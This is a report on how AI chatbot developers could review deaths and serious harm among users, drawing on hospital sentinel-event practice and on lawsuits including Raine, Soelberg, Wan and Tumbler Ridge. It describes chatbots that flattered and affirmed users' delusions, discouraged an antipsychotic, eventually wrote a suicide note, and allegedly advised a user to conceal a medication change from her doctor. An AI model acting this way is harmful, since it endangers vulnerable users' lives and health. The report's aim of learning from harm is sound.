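# How AI developers can learn from serious harm to individual users

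## Serious harm to users and the case for reviewing it

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. About half of American adults use chatbots and 14 percent use them for companionship or emotional support, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS).

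Some users have died, killed someone or fallen seriously ill after long exchanges with a chatbot. Relatives, doctors and state attorneys general have asked what part the exchanges played. The chatbots' developers also face the question of what they could learn from such cases to make similar ones less likely.

### Four kinds of harm

- Suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, alleging that its app caused the death of her 14-year-old son.
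- Violence to others. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.
- Delusional crises. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, while ChatGPT's replies affirmed his "spiritual awakening".
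- Dangerous medical advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, 31, allege that ChatGPT helped her plan to come off her epilepsy medicine and that this contributed to her death, as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

One case can fall into several of these categories. Soelberg's alleged delusion preceded both a killing and a suicide, and the man whom Shah and Morrin describe also turned down an antipsychotic, saying that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. JCOTS found documented cases among both adults and minors, and with both general-purpose chatbots and those sold as companions. In one test that simulated teenagers' health crises on 25 chatbots, the general-purpose ones responded appropriately more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the companions.

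### What is alleged and what is established

Much of what the public knows about these events comes from lawsuits, and a complaint gives only one side's account. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets published by a wellness app, found that as of 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The only substantive ruling in the survey came in Garcia's case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties then settled, and Garcia permanently withdrew the case in October 2026, so no trial tested her allegations.

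Many more suits are pending. On 13 and 14 October 2026 alone, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. A state might well prove that without establishing whether any conversation caused a particular death. The families' suits address causation more directly. A San Francisco court had coordinated twelve of them by February (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026).

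Research has not settled the matter either. JCOTS found little evidence of a population-wide causal link, though a growing number of studies find a correlation between chatbot use and emotional harm. Causation is hard to establish because the products are new and change constantly, and the people who use them differ in many other ways that affect their health. In one study that JCOTS reviewed, researchers read more than 390,000 chat messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm. When those users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 percent of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10 percent. These figures are alarming for the 19 people studied, but they are weak evidence about ordinary users because everyone in the sample had reported harm. They also cannot show how the same people would have fared with better replies.

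The difficulty remains even when doctors have both the patient and the transcript, as Shah and Morrin did. ChatGPT told the man that his brain was "finally unboxed", played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed. In the same exchange, it also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But he had also taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had slept about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin judge the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. They too consider it unclear how often such cases are new illness and how often they are an old illness getting worse.

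Sometimes even the text of the conversation is missing. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a man who poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. The Jerusalem Post reported that they had no access to his conversation log, so they could never be certain what the chatbot had replied.

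### The basic terms

A user-harm incident is an event in which a person dies or is seriously hurt and the use of an AI system may have contributed. The definition doesn't require proof of cause, because a developer would have to investigate the event to find that proof. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that months later her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had set up to act as a therapist. She had written there about suicidal thoughts that her parents and her human therapist didn't know about. The chatbot suggested professional help and gave her the number of 988, the US crisis line. Her death counts as a user-harm incident even though her parents chose not to sue and nobody can say whether a different chatbot would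 have changed the outcome. A Virginia bill that JCOTS examined was similarly broad. It defined a "covered incident" as a death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency with a link to the chatbot.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wan saw a doctor on 29 January, about two weeks before she died, and her parents allege that ChatGPT had advised her not to mention that she was reducing her medicine. If the doctor had found out and restored the dose in time, the same conversation with ChatGPT would have been a near miss. The developer could have learned just as much from it but would have been much less likely to hear about it.

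A contributing factor makes harm more likely but is not enough to cause it alone. In the London case that Shah and Morrin describe, lack of sleep is a plausible contributing factor, and the chatbot's flattery may be another. Factors can also affect each other. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with two known faults of chatbots: sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and hallucination, the confident statement of things that are false. This mechanism is provisional, but if it is roughly right, the question of whether the illness or the chatbot was "the" cause has no good answer, and a developer should look for the factors it can change.

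Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have revealed more to the people around her, and that "she might be alive today". She may be right. But anyone reading the log now knows that Rottenberg died, so the darkest passages stand out from months in which she also asked for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. NPR calculated from OpenAI's figures that more than a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the great majority of them do not go on to die by suicide. A fair reviewer therefore judges each reply by what the conversation contained at that moment. Some replies were clearly wrong even by that standard. ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note for Rottenberg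 but later wrote one, which would have been a failure even if she had lived.

### Three purposes of an inquiry

People want different things from an inquiry into a death. Learning means finding conditions to change so that fewer people are harmed. Accountability means deciding who failed in a duty and what should follow. Compensation means deciding what someone owes to the injured person or the family. People can pursue all three in a single lawsuit. Wan's parents, for example, want compensatory damages, punitive damages and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT handles medical advice.

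The purposes conflict when people are asked to be candid. Imagine an engineer who, some weeks before a death, saw a test result suggesting that a safeguard weakened in long conversations. She meant to raise it, but a product launch took up her week and she forgot. Someone who wants to prevent the next death needs her account because it raises useful questions, such as who else saw the result and why the launch could go ahead without anyone reading it. The family's lawyer wants the same account as evidence that the company knew of a danger, and her managers may want it as grounds to dismiss her. Once she understands this, she has good reason to say little, and the safeguard may stay weak. But a promise to keep her account secret could deprive the family of the fact their case depends on.

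Plaintiffs already use material of this sort. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' October complaints draw on whistleblowers' warnings and on OpenAI's admissions about AI agents that broke into another company's systems. The law firm Edelson (2026), which represents families, stresses the allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. The families have good reason to want such facts made public. Staff at any developer who read those complaints will also notice that an internal warning was used in a lawsuit against the company.

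Lawsuits have other drawbacks as a way to learn. Courts split an event into separate cases according to who is suing. Soelberg's last conversations are the subject of a state case about the killing of his mother and a federal case about his suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A reviewer inside OpenAI could read the conversations once and ask about both deaths. Outsiders may also learn nothing from a settlement, even if it compensates the family. Moen notes that the terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket.

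Still, without the lawsuits, many of these deaths would have stayed private. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025, and the first public reports of ChatGPT's alleged part in her death came eleven months later, when her mother sued, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1535* (2026). A review meant for learning cannot replace the courts, so it has to work alongside them.

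### Why hospitals are a useful comparison

Hospitals have faced this conflict for decades. In the United States, accredited hospitals must review every sentinel event, a patient safety event that results in death, severe harm or permanent harm. Their experience is relevant to a developer for two reasons.

The first is that hospitals serve people who are already at risk. Some psychiatric patients will die by suicide even where the care is good, so a death does not by itself prove a fault. General-purpose chatbots also serve such people, though their developers never set out to do so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI made a version of this point in its defence in court after the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, arguing that he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. Hospitals instead treat such risk as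 the starting point for their work, because their safeguards are meant for the people most likely to die.

Hospitals also rarely know whether a particular death was preventable, because nobody can rerun the patient's last month with a different nurse or drug. Rottenberg's therapist did not know that she was suicidal, and a clinic that reviewed her death would be as unsure as OpenAI about what might have saved her. Reviewers can proceed without knowing this, provided they ask what would lower the risk for the next person in her position.

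The comparison is imperfect in several ways, and the first is duty. Licensing, professional standards and long legal practice define what a clinician owes a suicidal patient, and a reviewer can judge her conduct against them. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, readily said that a human therapist would have started by talking about the suicidal thoughts. No comparable standard binds a chatbot's developer. When a family sued over an overdose, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Until courts or legislators define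 the duty, a developer that reviews a death must choose its own standard.

A developer also usually does not learn what happened to a user. A hospital knows when a patient dies on the ward, but when a user stops writing, the company cannot tell whether she recovered, lost interest, moved to another chatbot or died. Even Rottenberg's parents took months to discover that a chatbot had been involved.

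A developer can reconstruct a conversation far more reliably than hospital reviewers can reconstruct a patient's care. The reviewers rely on notes and the memories of tired staff, while the developer normally has nearly every word exchanged between the user and the system, with timestamps. Shah and Morrin could not rule out that their patient had asked for flattery in a separate chat they could not see, but the company could have checked. However, the developer's record does not cover what users do outside the conversation. The log shows that ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

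Finally, a developer can change the product for everyone at once. A hospital that improves its discharge procedure has to train each ward and then keep checking that people follow it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model that Wan had allegedly used, from ChatGPT for all users on 13 February 2026. Such changes can prevent harm on a large scale, but a bad change reaches everyone just as fast. JCOTS found that some users become so attached to a chatbot that an update to its personality causes grief and distress. Withdrawing a model can also end an inquiry too early. OpenAI answered both the Wan suit and the overdose suit by pointing out that the version in question is no longer available, but that doesn't establish whether newer versions have the same fault.

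## How hospitals review a sentinel event

The Joint Commission, a non-profit founded in 1951, accredits hospitals and other health organisations in the United States. In 1996 it adopted a Sentinel Event Policy, its rules for how accredited organisations review sentinel events. The current text, *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026), varies slightly between its manuals for different kinds of provider. The telehealth edition lists fewer events but still includes suicide, so the duty to review also applies to accredited services that treat patients remotely.

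### Origins

Root cause analysis (RCA) is a structured review in which reviewers ask repeatedly why an event happened until they find faults in the system. *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* (Liepelt and Kirchhoff, 2025) traces RCA to high-reliability industries, where a single accident can be catastrophic. *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event* (Liepelt, Sundal and Kirchhoff, 2023) dates its formal introduction to health care to 1996, when the Commission adopted it.

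In the early years, the Commission put a hospital on "accreditation watch" after a sentinel event and gave it 30 days to submit an RCA and a plan, according to Relias Media's *JCAHO clarifies sentinel events, compliance*. Some hospitals had been treating firing someone as the solution. Relias Media's *Ambushed by a catastrophic error?* gives the example of a resident doctor who misreads a chart after sleeping three hours in two days. Firing that doctor would not prevent the next exhausted resident from making the same mistake, so the Commission stopped accepting a change of personnel as a sufficient answer.

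The Commission kept revising the policy. One early change, the third in a single year, extended the deadline from 30 to 45 days, according to Relias Media's *JCAHO sentinel events policy revamped again*. The definition then also covered events that carried only a risk of death or serious injury, including some near misses, but the general definition no longer does. The emphasis on systems lasted. The Joint Commission's *Comprehensive Accreditation Manual for Hospitals* (2011) lists among its goals changing a hospital's culture, systems and processes to make another such event less likely.

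### Which events count

Under the Joint Commission's current definition, a sentinel event must reach a patient, and harm primarily related to the natural course of the patient's illness does not count. Severe harm qualifies even if it is temporary, as does permanent harm even if it is slight. The Commission also lists examples, such as surgery on the wrong patient, the killing of a staff member on site and the discharge of a baby to the wrong family. It expects a full analysis even if the hospital is unsure whether an event qualifies.

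Suicide makes the exclusion for natural illness hard to apply. Depression can be fatal, so a hospital could argue that almost any psychiatric patient's suicide came from the illness and not from the care. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case has a similar shape. The Commission avoids the argument with a fixed rule. It counts a death from self-inflicted injury if the person died:

- in a health care setting;
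- within seven days of discharge from inpatient care or an emergency department; or
- during, or within seven days of leaving, certain behavioural health services, namely day treatment, partial hospitalisation, intensive outpatient programmes, residential care, group homes and transitional supportive living.

Until 2024, the Joint Commission's rule covered suicides only among patients in round-the-clock care and those who had left it, or an emergency department, within the previous 72 hours. The Commission's *Revised definition of suicide in Sentinel Event Policy* explains that it extended this period to seven days after reviewing research on when patients are at highest risk. For the first year under the new rule, the Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) lists 64 reported suicides within seven days of discharge from a ward or emergency department. Of these, 27 percent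 occurred on the day of discharge, 48 percent one to three days later, and 25 percent on days four to seven, which the old rule would have missed. These figures can't show whether seven days is the right cutoff, because the rule doesn't ask hospitals to count later deaths.

Anyone who knows the date of discharge and the date of death can apply a time window. A test based on cause would be circular, because the hospital would have to investigate a death to decide whether to investigate it. It would also leave the decision to people who may prefer not to investigate. However, a time window leaves out a patient who dies on the eighth day after a careless discharge, and it includes patients whose care had no discernible fault. In a few of the suicides reported for 2024, reviewers found no causal or contributing factor. The Commission allows a review to conclude that nothing could be improved,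 as long as it reaches that conclusion after the analysis.

A developer could use a time window for the same reason, but would need a different starting point because chatbot use has no equivalent of hospital discharge.

### From the event to the follow-up

The Joint Commission expects a hospital's response to run roughly as follows.

1. A team stabilises the patient, tells the patient and family what happened, and supports both the family and the staff involved.
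2. The hospital notifies its leaders and starts investigating immediately.
3. Within 45 business days of the event, or of learning about it, the hospital completes a "comprehensive systematic analysis", most often an RCA, and a corrective action plan. If it has reported the event, it submits both to the Commission without the names of patients or staff.
4. A patient safety specialist at the Commission judges whether the analysis is thorough and credible and whether the plan is acceptable. If the response falls short, the specialist advises the hospital, which has 15 more business days to resubmit.
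5. The hospital and the Commission agree on a follow-up. This is often a numerical measure of success, which the hospital tracks for at least 120 days.

In a thorough analysis, the team repeatedly asks "why?" about each step that led to the event until it reaches causes in the system, and looks for places where a redesign might lower the risk. A credible analysis is accurate and free of contradictions, covers every potential cause, and explains any answer of "not applicable". Contributors should include someone who works close to the process and, when appropriate, a patient or family member. Senior leaders need not join the team's daily work, but one should help decide on or approve the resulting changes.

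To be acceptable, the plan must include the job title of the person responsible for each change, a date, how the hospital will evaluate the change, and when it will try something else. At least one action must be of intermediate or greater strength on the action hierarchy, which ranks training and reminders as weak and redesign as strong, so a hospital cannot respond to a death with training alone.

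Suppose a man dies by suicide four days after leaving a psychiatric ward, and nobody made the follow-up call that the ward's rules require within 48 hours. The hospital changes its record system so that each discharged patient stays on a named nurse's list until the nurse logs the call. It might measure success by the share of discharged patients called on time, with a target of 90 percent. If it reached only 70 percent after four months, the Commission could ask for another four months of data, and a second miss could affect the hospital's accreditation.

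This would be a process measure, a count of how often staff carried out a safeguard. It would show whether the nurses were making the calls, but not whether fewer patients were dying. The Commission's measures are usually process measures because they come from audits of whether a change has lasted. This choice is understandable, since one hospital has too few suicides in four months to learn much from counting them. However, a hospital can satisfy every requirement without finding out whether its remedy works.

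Liepelt and colleagues interviewed the six members of an RCA team at a Norwegian hospital where a baby had died about twelve hours after birth in 2021. Norway has no equivalent of the Commission's policy, but its law requires hospitals to report serious unexpected events, and its RCA guideline draws on work at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team struggled to collect records from several systems. Police officers had to question the staff first, which delayed the team's interviews. Three of the six members were doctors and none was a midwife, which one of the doctors regretted.

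The hospital had about 6,000 employees and did only two to four root cause analyses (RCAs) a year. Its chief quality officer thought this was too few, but the team considered a full RCA after every undesirable event unsustainable and wanted national guidance on a shorter version. This was a single case, and other hospitals may be better prepared, but it suggests that even a large, well-staffed organisation can sustain only a few full reviews a year.

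### How to state a cause

The Joint Commission recommends, but does not require, four rules for writing down a cause. It takes them from a Department of Veterans Affairs handbook.

- Show clearly how the cause led to the effect.
- Describe what happened in specific and accurate words, and avoid vague or negative ones.
- Give a preceding cause for every human error or breach of procedure.
- Call a failure to act a cause only if somebody already had a duty to act.

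In the missed-call example, "the nurse was careless" would break the first three rules. A better statement would be: "The ward left follow-up calls to whoever was on shift and kept no list, so each nurse assumed a colleague had phoned, which made it less likely that anyone would notice the patient's decline." This version gives the hospital something to change. It is also easier for the nurse to accept, and she is most likely to know whether it is true.

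The fourth rule protects against hindsight bias. Without it, reviewers could always name another omission, such as the ward not phoning every day or a doctor not visiting the man at home. The missed call counts as a cause because the ward's rules required the call.

But the same rule favours organisations that accept few duties. If the ward had never promised to phone anyone, its failure to call would not count as a cause, even though the man would have been just as alone. The requirement to look for useful redesigns partly makes up for this, because reviewers can propose a follow-up call even if nobody had a duty to make one.

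The problem is greater for chatbot developers, who have no settled professional duties. If OpenAI's staff reviewed Sophie Rottenberg's death under this rule, they could list the lack of an alert to another person as a cause only if the company had already taken on a duty to send one. A developer that wants to use the rule should first write down what its product must do when, for example, a user describes a plan for suicide. It should also record missing safeguards as possible improvements, even where it had no duty to provide them.

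### Incentives to report

Accredited hospitals must analyse every sentinel event, but they may choose whether to report it to the Joint Commission. The Commission encourages them to report, and those that do get help from a specialist who has clinical training, a certificate in patient safety and experience of reviewing similar events.

The event itself does not affect a hospital's accreditation. A speaker in Relias Media's account of the early policy pointed out that someone can make a deadly mistake at a hospital that meets every standard. But a wilful failure to respond can affect accreditation. If a hospital still has not submitted its analysis 45 days after the due date, the Commission's specialists can recommend changing its accreditation status. Managers therefore have little reason to hide a death from the Commission and a strong reason to examine one they have reported.

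The Commission also allows only specially trained staff to read the analyses hospitals send. Once it has completed its review and confirmed that the hospital's changes have lasted, it removes identifying details. It then pools the findings in a database without the names of patients, caregivers or organisations, and uses them to warn other hospitals about common events. Legal privilege separately determines whether a court could order a hospital to hand over its own copy of an analysis.

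The process is weakest when nobody reports an event. The Commission's surveyors are instructed not to search for sentinel events when they inspect a hospital, or to ask about those already reported. They examine how the hospital responds to such events in general and can object if it has not completed an analysis in time, but they do not judge the quality of the analysis. Only the specialists do that, and they see only the events reported to them. A hospital could therefore leave a death unreported, write a poor analysis and never have anyone outside review it.

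### What the counts show

The Commission received 1,575 reports of sentinel events in 2024, 12 percent more than in 2023. The Joint Commission's review gives these as the five most common types:

| Type of event | Reports in 2024 | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | 776 | 49% |
| Wrong surgery | 127 | 8% |
| Delay in treatment | 126 | 8% |
| Suicide | 122 | 8% |
| Object left in the body | 119 | 8% |

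Suicide was a small share of the events but accounted for 37 percent of the 332 deaths.

The Commission warns against using these counts of reports to draw conclusions about how common an event is or whether it is becoming more common. Becker's Hospital Review's *11 most common sentinel events in 2024* reports that the Commission regards them as a small portion of the true number. The Commission accredits more than 23,000 organisations and programmes, according to the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026), so it received about one report for every fifteen of them. In the policy's early years, Relias Media published an estimate that the true figure was 10 to 20 events per hospital per year.

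Changes in definition can make such counts misleading. Reported suicides rose from 71 in 2023 to 122 in 2024, the first year of the wider definition, which seems to explain most of the rise. About 16 of the people who died had left hospital four to seven days earlier, and another 22 were enrolled in day or intensive outpatient programmes. The old definition covered neither group. Subtracting both gives a rough total of 84, close to the 71 to 81 reported annually over the previous four years.

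The share of reports that came from hospitals themselves also rose, from 69 percent in 2013 (648 of 933) to 99 percent in 2024 (1,560 of 1,575). Hospitals may have come to trust the process, but reports from everyone else fell from 285 to 15. In the Joint Commission (2024) summary of the previous year, this group included patients and anonymous sources. The reason for the fall isn't clear from the figures. When nearly all reports come from the organisations under review, the reports will leave out whatever those organisations don't notice or prefer not to mention.

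The counts are more useful for showing what reviewers find. For the 122 suicides, they identified 1,001 contributing factors, about eight per death. The most common, a lack of shared understanding within the care team, made up only 9 percent of the total, so a search for one root cause would have missed most of the factors. Staff not following policies, such as those on suicide screening, came next at 7 percent. Under the Commission's advice on causes, a reviewer should then ask why the staff did not follow them.

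### The change in 2027

On 1 January 2027 the Commission will adopt the list of "serious reportable events" kept by the National Quality Forum, an affiliated non-profit that develops health care standards. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia have rules or policies on reporting such events, and hospitals in states that require reports have had to use two sets of definitions. The new list has 28 events, 13 of which correspond to events the Commission already names. The Commission will also keep three of its own, all concerning violence against staff. Reporting to the Commission will remain voluntary, although state law may require a report to the state.

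The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum will broaden the rule on suicide to cover attempts as well as deaths, including attempts that staff interrupt before any injury. The rule will apply from when a person presents for care until seven days after discharge or release, in any setting that screens for suicide risk, including doctor's offices and telehealth appointments. It will exclude self-harm without intent to die, and patients who were able to make their own decisions and left against medical advice. The change should help reviewers, because someone who survives an attempt can explain what happened and what might have helped.

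The National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) advises organisations to report an event whenever they learn of it, however much time has passed, and notes that they may learn of it from the family. Relatives can also complain to the hospital, the Commission or the state health department.

The guidance treats every suicide or attempt within the seven days as avoidable under generally accepted standards of care, which a time window alone does not require. This presumption is useful for opening a review because it prevents a hospital from dismissing a death as inevitable. But it could be wrong about a particular patient, and unfair to the staff who treated her, so a reviewer should be free to abandon it after examining the evidence.

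## What AI developers do and must report today

An accredited hospital has a written policy that states which deaths to review, by when, and what the analysis must contain. Large AI developers have published a good deal about how their chatbots should respond to a user in crisis and how staff handle dangerous conversations, but much less is public about what they do after learning that a user has died.

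### What the companies describe

OpenAI's description is the most detailed. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), automated systems flag conversations that may involve violence, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may get a notice when staff see signs of acute distress. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the investigations team and the legal department answer to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

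These procedures all concern users who are still alive. They start when a conversation is flagged and end with a ban, a referral or a notice. OpenAI also promises to improve its methods based on "observed usage" and expert advice. But its description doesn't include a review that begins when the company hears of a death, a person responsible for that review or a commitment to publish the findings.

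Less is public about the other three companies. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares developers' public policies as of February 2026. At Anthropic, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) detects talk of suicide and triggers a banner with crisis resources. If Google's Gemini classifies a message as very likely to concern self-harm, it redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) read the safety frameworks of eleven developers for *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They found that Anthropic has an email address for users' safety reports and an anonymous channel for employees. At Google DeepMind, they found a reward programme for people who discover vulnerabilities but no general reporting channel.

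Neither comparison describes a review after a user's death at Anthropic or Google. Such reviews may still take place, as Sidhu and colleagues caution that public frameworks don't show everything a company does internally. Character.AI is not among the eleven developers they cover, and Saltz and Leibowicz mention it only as an example of a companion app. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission asked Character.AI, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and others about their safety practices for children and teenagers, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Megan Garcia settled her case before a trial could show how Character.AI had examined her son's death.

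The companies have discussed some of these problems with each other. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026. Its paper *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, published that June, draws on what company representatives said there. The paper sorts their practices into six types of response, such as referring users to a hotline or guiding them through calming exercises. Its summary covers how chatbots detect and answer messages about suicide, and describes evaluating "outcomes that actually matter" as an unsolved problem. The summary does not mention reviews after a death.

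In their primer for the same workshop, Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity and competition limit what companies share. Participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for each company to evaluate its own system by its own standards. Some suggested that a trusted third party could store sensitive conversations and let researchers study them.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death that August, as FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* reported. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months, and that OpenAI's automated systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that no one stepped in.

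OpenAI responded on the day of the lawsuit with a post, *Helping people when they need it most*. In it, OpenAI referred to recent cases without naming Raine and acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI also said that month it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI then introduced parental controls in the autumn and published an update in October on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations. By April 2026 it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user might need support. Meanwhile, in court, it pointed to Raine's earlier risk factors.

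A learning review would have begun with when OpenAI first heard of the death. The lawsuit came more than four months later, and OpenAI's public statements don't establish whether it knew earlier. Reviewers would then have asked:

- What did the automated systems detect in each month, and what did each detection set off?
- Did ChatGPT's replies get worse as the conversations grew longer, and if so, when?
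- Could anyone at OpenAI have seen the flags, and what could that person have done?
- Which change would have made the most difference to a user in Raine's position?

OpenAI's admission about long conversations partly answers the second question for ChatGPT in general, but not for Raine. The parents' complaint offers an answer to the first, but it is still an allegation. The parental controls suggest an answer to the fourth, because they give the company an adult to notify, but they work only if a parent knows about them and links the two accounts. OpenAI does not say in its description how many families have done so.

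The changes may well be good, but without a published analysis, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI chose them to address what went wrong in Raine's conversations or to answer public criticism. A change could easily answer the criticism without fixing the problem. A parent might never link the accounts, for instance, while a fault in how the model handles long conversations would affect every user.

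### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to one lawsuit, reported by Bond, they flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later described what happened next in a letter to the Canadian government. Staff considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning".

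Some employees had disagreed and urged the company's leaders to notify police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. About a dozen employees had reviewed the activity, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the families' law firm, Edelson, that draws on the same reporting.

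Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

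News of the earlier ban broke ten days after the attack, in reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian ministers summoned the company, and O'Leary then sent a letter on 26 February promising better criteria for referrals, a direct point of contact for Canadian police, local crisis resources and stronger detection of banned users who return. O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff could refer the case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

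In April Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient" (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Seven families sued that month, and 30 people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province sued on 21 September, claiming that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

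A learning review would have had at least five questions to answer. By early December 2026 the public record answered them only in part.

| Question for a review | What is public |
|---|---|
| What did staff read in June 2025? | Not yet known in full. A US judge has ordered the release of the conversations with most redactions removed. |
| Who decided against a referral, and why? | OpenAI cites its threshold at the time. Plaintiffs allege that executives overruled the safety team, and OpenAI disputes their account. |
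| How did a banned user return? | OpenAI had a system for detecting returning users, and it missed her. The company has not explained why. |
| When did the criteria change, and did anyone recheck older cases? | The change came some months before the letter. OpenAI has given no exact date. |
| Would a referral have prevented the attack? | British Columbia asserts that it could have. Nobody has established what the police would have done. |

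The most heated dispute is over who made the decision. The September complaints allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overrode the investigators' recommendation. Kwon told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations had played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Who decided matters a great deal for accountability, but for learning it would be more useful to know whether the people who had read the conversations could make a referral themselves, and whether anyone recorded their disagreement and reviewed it later.

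The date of the rule change deserves more attention. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the shooting, it already had records of a banned account that met the new standard for police referral, and apparently nobody reopened the case. O'Leary's wording suggests the change came before the shooting but doesn't settle it. Global News asked for the exact date (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*), and OpenAI had not answered similar questions the day before.

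One remedy is to recheck old cases whenever the threshold changes. Developers can do this if they have kept the conversations, whereas hospitals rarely can, because their former patients have gone home and their notes are incomplete. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI had agreed to recheck earlier cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

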